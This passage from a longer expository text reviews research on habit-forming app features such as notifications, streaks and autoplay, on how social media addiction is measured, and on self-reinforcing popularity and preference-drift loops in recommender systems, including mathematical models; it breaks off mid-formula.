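Notifications act as the trigger step, but sending more of them can backfire, as it did at Facebook. This is partly because people stop noticing a message they have seen many times.

Duolingo, the language-learning app, tried to keep its daily reminders from becoming repetitive by varying their wording. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described the system in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). The system scores each message by how often people do a lesson after getting it. When a user receives a message, the system lowers that message's score for them and lets it recover over time, so they don't see the same one every day. Some messages suit only certain people, such as those with a streak to protect, and the system has to allow for that when it compares messages.

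In a live test, this increased the number of people using Duolingo each day by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. The comparison group also got reminders, so these figures measure only the effect of choosing the wording well. The effect on any one person is small, but the company sends millions of reminders a day, and choosing a better one costs almost nothing extra.

Turning notifications off has mixed effects on how people feel. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, reports a two-week trial in which people who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out, so the internal trigger to check their phones evidently remained without the external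 one.

### Streaks, points and payments

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app. It works as the investment step because each day adds to what the user would lose by stopping. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going only if both send a photo or video every day, so each friend also becomes a trigger for the other.

Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch isolated the effect of the streak count in *On or Off Track* (2023). Across seven studies, people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same things. Keeping the streak had become a goal of its own, and the effect was weaker when people could repair a break.

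GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed streak counters from users' profiles in 2016. Lukas Moldon, Markus Strohmaier and Johannes Wachs found in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2021) that long streaks then became rarer and people worked less at weekends. Days with exactly one contribution also became less common, which suggests that some users had been making token changes to keep their streaks going. GitHub removed the counters for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised trial, but the timing and the kinds of activity that fell make another explanation unlikely.

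Duolingo learners may also make only a token effort, since one short lesson is enough to extend a streak. But they have usually chosen to build the habit, and the fear of losing a 90-day streak can get them to practise when they are tired. Daily use serves both the company and the learner as long as the lessons teach something. A learner who repeats an easy lesson at 11.55 p.m. just to keep a streak still adds to the company's daily use, but learns little of the language.

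Duolingo also offers a "streak freeze", which protects the count when someone misses a day. This fits Silverman and Barasch's finding about repairs, as well as Lally and colleagues' finding that missing one day made little difference to how a habit formed. A strict streak counter resets to zero after one missed day, so it may drive away people whose habits are nearly intact.

Points, badges and leagues provide the reward step. Some apps also pay people, which can backfire. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who expected a tangible reward for doing something interesting were less inclined to do it afterwards for its own sake. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. Payment may therefore get people to try an app without giving them a reason to stay once the payments end. Regulators took notice of this practice because of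 TikTok Lite, which rewarded people for watching videos.

### Refreshing, scrolling and autoplay

Pull-to-refresh lets users load new posts by dragging a feed down and letting go. It combines an easy action with a variable reward. Loren Brichter introduced it in 2009 in Tweetie, an independent Twitter app. Critics compare the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine, and the reward schedule is similar if new posts are ready to load. But this resemblance doesn't show how much the gesture adds to the appeal of the posts themselves.

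Infinite scroll loads more items as the user nears the bottom of a page. The designer Aza Raskin built an early version in 2006 so that people wouldn't have to click to the next page, and he has since said he regrets its effects. In Fogg's terms, infinite scroll makes continuing so easy that users need almost no motivation to do it. It also removes a stopping cue, a point at which someone has to decide whether to go on. A company could measure the effect by bringing pages back for a random group of users, but published evidence of this kind is scarce.

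Researchers have better evidence on autoplay, which removes the stopping cue between videos, because Netflix users can turn it off without changing anything else. For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never disabled autoplay. A randomly chosen half turned it off for 10 to 17 days. The participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare those days with the previous six months without relying on anyone's memory.

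With autoplay off, people watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between videos grew by about 24 seconds. These longer pauses more likely reduced viewing by giving people a chance to stop than by taking up viewing time, since it would take more than fifty of the added delays to make up 21 minutes. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds, which Schaffner told UChicago News is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider why they came.

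Autoplay kept people watching once they had started, but over these two weeks it had no effect on the time between sessions. It is therefore a weaker example of habit-building than a streak or a notification, even though it added more viewing time than many features do.

The study has some weaknesses. The participants knew they had turned autoplay off, the sample was small, and they shared their accounts with about two other people on average. It also can't show whether the effect would last. Before telling the participants the results, the researchers asked them whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience, and they were split.

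### How much use comes from habit

The best measurement of the whole habit loop comes from an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists wanted to separate habit formation, where using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, from self-control problems, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

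To measure habit formation, researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Without a habit, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. But the group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less per day over the three weeks after that, so about 63% of the effect remained from one period to the next. At that rate, a change in the habit would lose half its strength every four or five weeks.

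The participants predicted this persistence fairly well but hardly acted on it. They had learned of the bonus three weeks before it began, and someone who took their own habits into account would have started cutting down early to make the money easier to earn. The participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the economists' model predicted for such a person.

To measure self-control problems, the economists let another randomly chosen group of participants set daily time limits for their apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it on the spot. Nobody was paid to use the limits, yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for a restriction on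 themselves suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without it.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the results in a model to estimate how much self-control problems increase use. Without habit formation, the estimate is 22 minutes a day, the amount that the limits removed. With habit formation, it rises to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, because each extra minute today makes tomorrow's temptation stronger. In the terms of the first section, the loop multiplies the initial push by 48/22, or about 2.2, which implies a gain of roughly 0.54.

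The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The model also leaves out the social loop, in which one person's use draws in their friends, so the true multiplier could be higher. The economists guided people through setting their limits, and think merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief for policymakers, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief notes that the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms and that the participants were adults with an average age of 34, so its figures may not apply well to teenagers using TikTok today.

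Habit formation is harmful when it increases use that people already regret. Even then, the benefit of cutting back was modest in this experiment. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly by improving concentration, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

### Addiction or habit

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean habit combined with poor self-control, as is standard in economics. Clinicians use the word more narrowly, for behaviour that someone can't control and continues despite serious harm. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, do not list social media addiction as a disorder. The World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder.

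In November 2026, an international commission writing in *The Lancet Psychiatry* estimated that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), the term covers gaming, social media, online shopping, compulsive searching for information or medical advice, and some sexual behaviour. Use is problematic when it harms a person's everyday life, relationships or work, not simply when it takes up many hours. The commission attributes part of the problem to infinite scroll, autoplay, personalised recommendations and notifications, and wants governments to regulate platforms. It also acknowledges that poor mental health may lead to heavy use as well as result from it, and that studies define the problem so differently that their results are hard to compare.

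Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, with an average age of 44, for *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025). Of these users, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, according to SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals*. The symptoms that usually define addiction include cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*.

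The 2% is a rough estimate because it amounts to about eight people. It is compatible with the commission's 10%, which covers many more activities, and children as well as adults. Five separate online problems that each affected a different 2% of people would add up to 10%. Comparing Anderson and Wood's own two figures does count against everyday talk of addiction, because the same people answered both sets of questions. For every person with the symptoms, about nine thought they were at least somewhat addicted.

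Other surveys produce much higher figures. In *Social media addiction*, the German Centre for Mental Health (DZPG) reports that over a quarter of the more than 22,000 adults it surveyed used social media in an addictive way. *The Protective Role of Resilience in the Development of Social Media Addiction* reports that the largest international study put the prevalence at 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how it classified people.

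Much of this spread comes from researchers using different thresholds. The widely used Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale asks six questions, such as how often someone has tried to cut down and failed, and scores each answer from 1 to 5. Some researchers have proposed a threshold of 19 points out of 30, and others 24. A person who answers "sometimes" to five questions and "often" to the sixth scores 19, so they would be classified as at risk only under the lower threshold.

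*A mixed-methods study of problematic social media use, attention dysregulation* points out that there is no agreed clinical diagnosis against which to check either threshold. The scales are also prone to false positives, which matter a lot when a condition is rare. If 2% of people are addicted, and a questionnaire correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, a survey using it will report a prevalence of 11.6%, and about five out of six of the people flagged will not be addicted. Nobody knows the real error rates, so the high estimates could still be right, but a questionnaire alone can't settle the matter. Gunschera et al. (2026) warn that scales based on similarities to drug addiction can make normal behaviour look like an illness.

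Anderson and Wood attribute most heavy use to habit. The people they surveyed used Instagram for an average of about 10.5 hours a week, and more frequent users had stronger habits. But Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that frequent use did not by itself determine who was at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood also think the press encourages people to misjudge themselves. Between November 2021 and November 2024, US media published 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 containing "social media habit".

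Their second study tested whether the label does harm. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and guilt, while the other group only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control and more guilty (SMC España, 2025), and blamed both themselves and the platform more (Nature Asia, 2025). The result is worrying for anyone who uses the word loosely, but the design leaves some doubt about the cause. Reflecting on a bad habit without calling it an addiction might also have made people feel guilty. The study measured participants' feelings soon afterwards and did not measure whether they went on to use Instagram more.

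Whether people call heavy use a habit or an addiction affects what they do about it. A habit depends on its cues, so Nautilus passes on advice to turn off notifications, log out after each visit and find something else to do while queuing. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked in a similar way for most of the people who got them. Someone with withdrawal symptoms may need treatment as well. Even if heavy use is a habit, platforms still bear some responsibility for it, because they choose many of the cues and rewards that form it.

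## How popularity and feedback to creators reinforce themselves

When someone upvotes a question on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, the vote encourages the person who asked it. It also affects how the site ranks the question, so more people may see it and vote on it. *Good Question!* (2026), which reports an experiment with randomly assigned upvotes, treats the two effects as entangled. Each can start a reinforcing loop. Popular content gets more exposure, which makes it more popular, and attention encourages creators to make more of whatever attracted it.

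Platforms have good reasons to want both loops. Nobody can sample everything on a large site, and a download count is a quick clue to what is worth trying. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* describes the hope that good items will become popular early and that popularity rankings will then make them easier to find. Platforms also need a steady supply of posts and videos that people want, but they have limited authority over the people who make them, as Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms*. They can, however, tell creators when others like their work.

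### The Music Lab experiment

A song becomes a hit only once, so nobody can tell from its sales how much of its success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by having the same songs compete in several parallel markets. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by almost unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to and download as many songs as they liked.

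A randomly chosen fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads among the people who saw no counts.

The researchers ran this design twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment and from most to least downloaded in the second.

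In both experiments, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group without counts. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. An average song had only about 20 downloads per world, so chance alone would have caused some differences. But the worlds differed from one another more than two randomly split halves of the group without counts did.

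Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where popular songs also had the best positions. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited participants differently for the two experiments. About 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

A textbook model called Pólya's urn helps explain how early luck can last. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After the first pick, one song has two of the three downloads, so the next listener picks it with a probability of two thirds. After 100 picks, the chance that one song has received at least 75 of them is about 51%. If each listener chose by tossing a coin instead, the chance would be less than one in a million. The shares eventually settle because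 each new download changes them less, but they can settle at almost any value.

Music Lab's listeners also responded to the songs themselves. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people played, but had little effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This makes Music Lab more relevant to recommender systems, which also work mainly by influencing what people try.

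In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real by showing new participants the true download rankings in reverse order. Most songs kept much of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best ones eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so the misleading rankings harmed the market as a whole.

Upvotes can reinforce themselves more strongly than downvotes. In 2013, Muchnik and colleagues gave random comments on a social news site one fake upvote each, which raised the comments' final ratings by 25%. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but that other users created a balancing loop by adding enough upvotes to cancel them out.

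### Popularity in a retrained recommender

A recommender can create a popularity loop even if users never see download counts. Popular items appear in more people's histories, which gives the model more evidence for recommending them, and each recommendation can add them to more histories. Researchers use the term "popularity bias" for a tendency to recommend popular items too often.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this feedback loop in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), using about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and produced a list of films for every user. Simulated users picked films from their lists, usually near the top, and the researchers added those choices to the data for the next round.

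Suppose the data contain D ratings, and the recommended films are more popular than the average rated film by an amount θ. If users add K ratings from their lists, the average popularity in the data rises by

θ × K/(D + K)

With about a million ratings and one new rating from each user, that is only 0.6% of the gap per round. But as long as the recommender keeps favouring popular films, the change goes in the same direction every round. Over the 20 rounds, the average popularity of recommended films rose with all three recommenders the researchers tried, and the lists covered fewer of the available films.

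Women gave only a quarter of the ratings, and their simulated histories drifted further from their starting point than men's did, towards the tastes of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. Mansoury and colleagues note that this drift changed the record of people's preferences, not the preferences themselves. The simulated users could not resist it because they could choose only from what the recommender offered.

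Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, gave simulated users more freedom. They used purchase histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then retrained them every month for two simulated years. They also varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items rather than from a separate set of candidates. That set contained bestsellers (40%), the user's own past favourites (40%) and random items the user had never tried (20%).

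On the Amazon data, purchases generally became more concentrated as the adoption rate rose. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few take nearly all the sales. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did. In one comparison, purchases of coffee rose 36% as the adoption rate went from 0.2 to 0.8, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%.

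The loop concentrated consumption much more with some recommenders than with others. The three that concentrated Amazon purchases most had covered less than 8% of the items in their initial tests, while each of the other five had covered at least 39%. The changes were milder on Last.fm, where a recommender that looks for items similar to a user's earlier choices directed some listening towards obscure artists. Retraining reinforces whatever pattern a recommender starts with, which may not be a strong bias towards popular items.

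### Why individual diversity seems to rise and fall

Barlacchi and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for each person, which is low if someone spreads their consumption evenly over the items they have tried. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more even histories than those who relied on them less. Amazon users showed a similar but much weaker pattern with some recommenders. But individual diversity fell over the two years with every recommender and at every adoption rate.

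Both results can be true because the adoption rate mainly affected how diverse people's choices were at the start. Suppose the average coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in a group that seldom follows recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 in a group that often does. Both groups become less diverse, but the second is still more diverse than the first. The second group probably starts with a lower coefficient because recommendations replace some choices that would have gone to old favourites.

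The same team concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (October 2025) that the loop increases individual diversity. Their newer paper calls this increase illusory and says that the loop gradually narrows what people consume. The fall in diversity over time is weak evidence for this, because it also occurred when nobody followed the recommender (an adoption rate of zero), so something else must have caused at least part of it.

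One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their past favourites. Another is the measure itself. Someone who buys coffee and one new item every month has a coefficient of 0 after the first month, because they have bought two things once each. After a year, they have bought coffee 12 times and 12 other things once each, so their coefficient is 0.42. By this measure their purchases have become much less diverse, even though their habits haven't changed.

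Comparing adoption rates at the same date avoids this problem, so it shows the recommender's effect more clearly. But a more even history doesn't always mean that people discovered new items. On Last.fm, SpectralCF spread people's listening more evenly over artists they already knew without bringing those artists many new listeners.

### How feedback leads people to post more

Creators are rewarded with other people's attention. Facebook tested the effect of that attention in 2012, on a far larger scale than Lindström and colleagues' meme experiment. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy analysed three weeks of data from 48.9 million users in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (2016). All three worked for Facebook during the research.

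To estimate how feedback affects posting, Facebook made it slightly easier to respond to posts by randomly chosen users, since it couldn't make their friends respond. Friends of some users saw an open comment box instead of having to click first. Friends of some users also saw existing comments in full instead of only the number of comments. These changes raised the feedback users received by 0.2% to 1.3%. The people who wrote the posts didn't normally see the changed display, so it should have affected them only through their friends' responses. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect by comparing the change in feedback with the change in posting.

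Receiving 10% more feedback led people to write 0.7% more posts and give others 1.1% more likes and comments. If their friends responded in the same way, the loop gain from giving more feedback would be about 0.11. The extra posts could add at most another 0.07 if they attracted the usual amount of feedback. With a combined gain of 0.18, an initial increase in feedback would grow to only about 1.22 times its original size.

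The researchers also estimated these effects without using the randomisation, by comparing people who happened to receive more or less feedback. These estimates were four to six times as large as the randomised ones. They would put the combined gain between 0.75 and 1.08, making a modest loop look as if it might grow without limit. Randomisation keeps outside causes, such as a holiday, from distorting the estimate, but the experiment lasted only three weeks and tested only small changes in feedback.

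In an experiment with 993,676 people on a video-sharing platform, Zeng and colleagues tested a more direct form of encouragement. Some creators could receive messages from other users asking them to post more, while a control group could not. The messages immediately increased the supply of videos by about 13% without changing their quality. Creators who received them also sent about 16% more such messages to others, so the encouragement spread. Both effects faded over time. The 16% isn't a loop gain, because the number of extra messages depends on how many people were sending before.

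Making participation easier doesn't always increase it. *Ordeal by Innocence* (2019) describes a test in which a video platform opened a comment box once someone had watched for more than five seconds. People who saw the box wrote no more comments than those who didn't, and they became less engaged. On Facebook, the open box appeared under a friend's post, where a comment could please someone the viewer knew, but under a stranger's video it may have only interrupted the viewer.

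### Learning what earns likes

Feedback can also change what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then compared how much outrage each person expressed each day with the likes and shares that person's outraged tweets had received the day before.

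When feedback on their outrage doubled, people expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets, among other things. They suggest that this small effect could grow over time. But if likes rose once and stayed at the higher level, outrage would not necessarily keep rising by 2% or 3% every day, because people come to expect the extra likes. People who had been tweeting for longer did respond less to recent feedback.

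Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets, which were either mostly outraged or all neutral. Next, they chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often as the rounds went on. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for some participants, who learned to post those instead. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from the loop if their audience rewards it.

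The experiments show that people can learn from likes, but participants were told to pursue likes, and real users may care about them less. Participants also learned from the feed before receiving any likes. On their first choice, those who had scrolled through mostly outraged tweets were about five times as likely to pick the outraged option as the neutral one. They then responded less to likes than the other group, probably because they already knew what their audience wanted. Similarly, in the Twitter data, people in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, but likes affected them less.

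The loop also works through norms, since one person's rewarded post becomes part of what others take to be normal. The norm they copy may be exaggerated. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular tweets. Readers consistently thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they were.

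A feed's ranking also influences what creators learn from feedback, because a post needs exposure before it can earn likes. For instance, when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour comments and reshares, it also changed what creators could gain from provoking people.

### When users and creators both adapt

Most simulations let either users or creators change and hold the other group fixed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) let both change at once in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. Their model represents each user's tastes as a vector u and each creator's style as a vector v, both of length 1. The dot product of u and v is positive if the user likes the creator's content and negative if they dislike it.

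In each round, the recommender shows every user one creator, and is more likely to pick a creator the user will like. The user's tastes then change to

new u = rescale(u + ηfv)

where η sets the speed of change, f is positive for content the user likes and negative for content they dislike, and rescaling returns the vector to length 1. People therefore move towards what they like and away from what they don't. Creators adapt in a similar way, by moving towards the viewers who liked their work and away from those who disliked it.

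Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither users nor creators change too fast, this system almost always ends with either everyone sharing nearly the same tastes or users and creators splitting into two opposite camps.

The proof relies on the camps being unable to dissolve once they have formed. Content from someone's own camp draws them closer to it, and content from the other camp also moves them towards their own by pushing them away. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to this polarised state. If that sequence has a probability of at least p, the chance that it fails to occur in K attempts is at most (1 − p)ᴷ, which approaches zero as K grows. The proof doesn't determine how long this takes, and p could be so small that a real platform would never polarise. However, in simulations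 with 50 creators and 100 users, the system came close to polarising within 1,000 rounds.

Platforms sometimes show a small share of random content to broaden people's feeds. In this model, this gives every creator a chance of reaching every user, which is the condition that guarantees polarisation. More varied recommendations also speed up polarisation, because creators with overlapping audiences move in similar directions. Adding a reward for variety to the ranking score doesn't remove the problem.

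In the model, restricting each user's recommendations to the k creators closest to their tastes works better and can let several separate groups survive. The table gives results from Lin and colleagues' simulations with 50 creators. A polarisation score of 1 means all creators are identical or exactly opposite.

| Creators each user can see | Polarisation score | Variety in what one user sees |
|---|---|---|
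| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.27 is about what creators with random styles would get, so the strictest limit preserves almost all the diversity on the platform. But each user then sees almost no variety, which many people would call a filter bubble. The result is many small niches instead of two large camps, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether diversity across the platform or variety for each user matters more.

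The choice of measure can also hide the problem. When Lin and colleagues started the model from real film ratings and rewarded variety more strongly, the average distance between creators increased, which looks like more diversity, but the polarisation score also rose. Average distance is high when creators split into two equally large camps at opposite extremes, even though the platform then offers only two kinds of content.

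These results show the risk of testing diversity measures on users and creators who don't change, but they are not a forecast, because the model leaves out much of what keeps real platforms varied. In the model, nobody joins or leaves, people never get bored, and content someone dislikes always pushes them away. Polarisation weakened when Lin and colleagues held some of the users' characteristics fixed.

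### What limits the loops

Creators in Lin and colleagues' model respond to the average reaction of their viewers and lose nothing when others serve the same audience, so they also have no reason to avoid crowded subjects. Real creators, however, compete for views. If one cooking channel does well, others will copy it until each gets a smaller share, and someone who makes videos about an overlooked subject may then do better. Competition therefore spreads creators across subjects again, although a very large audience can support many imitators before that happens.

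Creators also compete for a fixed amount of their audience's time. Eckles and colleagues note that displaying one person's post more prominently can take attention from everyone else's. Suppose everyone on a platform posts 10% more, but their friends give the same total number of likes. Each post then gets about 9% fewer likes, which makes posting less rewarding. This balancing loop explains why encouragement that works for a few people may work less well when a company offers it to everyone.

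A single item's growth in popularity is also limited by how many new people it can reach. Someone who has already downloaded a song has no reason to download it again, and a joke is less funny the third time. In Barlacchi and colleagues' Last.fm simulations, the most popular music gained almost no new listeners and grew because existing listeners played it more. A creator can escape this limit by making something new. Followers gained from one successful post will see the next one, so the advantage can carry over even though each post fades.

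Extra success also seems to bring diminishing returns. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave randomly chosen people on four websites an early success, such as a donation or an award, and these people later did better than those who weren't chosen. Larger early successes didn't help much more than small ones.

Limits like these can stop a gap from widening without closing it. Salganik and colleagues report in their supplement that inequality in Music Lab was fairly stable by the time each world had received its roughly 700 visitors. It had settled at a higher level than among people who chose without seeing any counts.

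## Mathematical models of runaway loops

A feed can fill up with cooking videos even if the user's tastes never change. If watching them also makes the user like cooking more, the user's tastes change along with the feed. Researchers call this effect of viewing on tastes "preference drift". Several groups have modeled it with equations to work out when the loop settles down and when it drives a user's interests to extremes.

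### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item, or in a whole category such as cookery, as a number μ. A large positive μ means strong liking and a negative one means dislike. In their simplest model, each time the user sees the item,

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) × μ(t) + b

where k sets how strongly present interest affects the next change, and b is a constant push. With k = 0.05, b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, interest doubles in about 14 steps and passes 130 after 100.

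A negative k has the opposite effect. With k = −0.05 and b = 0.05, interest settles at −b/k = 1 wherever it starts. The expression −b/k matches the loop-gain formula from the first section with g = 1 + k, since a push of b on every round adds up to b/(1 − g). When k is positive, −b/k becomes a tipping point. With k = 0.05 and b = −0.05, someone who starts at exactly 1 stays there. After 100 steps, someone who starts at 1.1 reaches about 14, and someone who starts at 0.9 falls to about −12.

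Jiang and colleagues define two forms of degeneracy, their term for unlimited movement of interest away from its starting point. Interest μ(t) is weakly degenerate if its distance from the start, |μ(t) − μ(0)|, eventually passes every limit, even if interest keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if this distance tends to infinity, meaning that for any limit, the distance eventually passes it and stays beyond it. With many items, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

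Real reactions vary, so their two main theorems let chance affect each step. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that interest doesn't rise at the next step when its current level is μ. Theorem 1 requires a level μ₀ such that

- F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ μ₀, so interest above that level always has some chance of rising
- F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ₀, so interest below it always has some chance of falling.

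If F also varies smoothly enough, interest is weakly degenerate with probability 1. Jiang and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any limit B, some run of outward steps would carry interest past B. The run may be very unlikely, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, so with unlimited attempts it eventually happens.

Theorem 1 proves less than the word "degenerate" suggests, because its conditions don't require any reinforcement. An interest that moves up or down by coin toss meets them, as does one that shrinks by 5% at every step and then changes by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. The second interest would stay close to zero nearly all the time, and would be more than ten standard deviations away in fewer than one step in 10²². It would still pass every limit given infinite time, but not within a user's lifetime.

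Theorem 2 introduces reinforcement by adding two conditions. First, no single step can be larger than some fixed size. Second, for some ε greater than zero, interest must rise by more than ε per step on average once it is high enough, and fall by more than ε per step on average once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. Both theorems assume that the user keeps seeing the item forever. Under these conditions, a recommender that keeps showing the item can change how fast interest runs away but can't stop it.

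### Why accurate predictions speed up the drift

Jiang and colleagues compared recommenders by simulating a user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. The user clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. Interest rises by δ after a click and falls by δ otherwise. With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises on average by 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.0046, per showing. With μ = −1, it falls on average by the same amount.

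Each item has its own δ, drawn at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. The user's interest goes to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, although the paper states that Theorem 2 implies this for every item. When δ is negative, a click makes the user like the item less, and interest drifts back towards zero.

The table lists the five recommenders from the fastest degeneracy to the slowest, averaged over 30 runs.

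| Recommender | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The five items with the highest δ |
| Oracle | The five items the user currently likes most, known exactly |
| Thompson sampling | The top five after a random guess at each item's click rate, based on past clicks |
| UCB | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty |
| Random | Any five items |

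The Oracle is a perfectly accurate greedy recommender, which always picks what the user likes most at that moment. It drives interests to extremes quickly because it fills every slot with an item the user will probably click, and each click strengthens the interest that led to the recommendation. A less accurate recommender fills some slots with items the user ignores, and ignoring an item lowers the user's interest in it.

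Jiang and colleagues argue that accurate greedy ranking is the fastest route to degeneracy, but only if the fastest-growing interests eventually become the strongest, which they call the surfacing assumption. Suppose interest in cookery starts at 1 and grows by 5% per showing, while interest in chess starts at 0.5 and grows by 10%. If the user sees both every time, chess overtakes cookery after 15 steps. If the feed has room for only one, a greedy recommender always shows cookery and never measures how fast interest in chess would have grown. The Oracle got stuck in this way, but the Optimal Oracle did not. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking sped up degeneracy, because it brought faster-growing items to the top.

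### A user vector that always grows

In that model, liking one recipe has no effect on interest in another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) uses a more realistic model based on matrix factorisation, a standard method that gives each item a list of numbers x and each user a list u of the same length. An item's score s for a user is the dot product of the two lists. The predicted probability that the user will like the item is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

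The recommender picks items by softmax, showing each with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score. A larger β favours high scores more sharply. If two items score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets 62% of the showings at β = 0.5 and 88% at β = 2. As β grows, the top item's share approaches 100%.

Kalimeris and colleagues then assume that the user's true probability of liking an item is a little more extreme than the prediction:

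π = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s)

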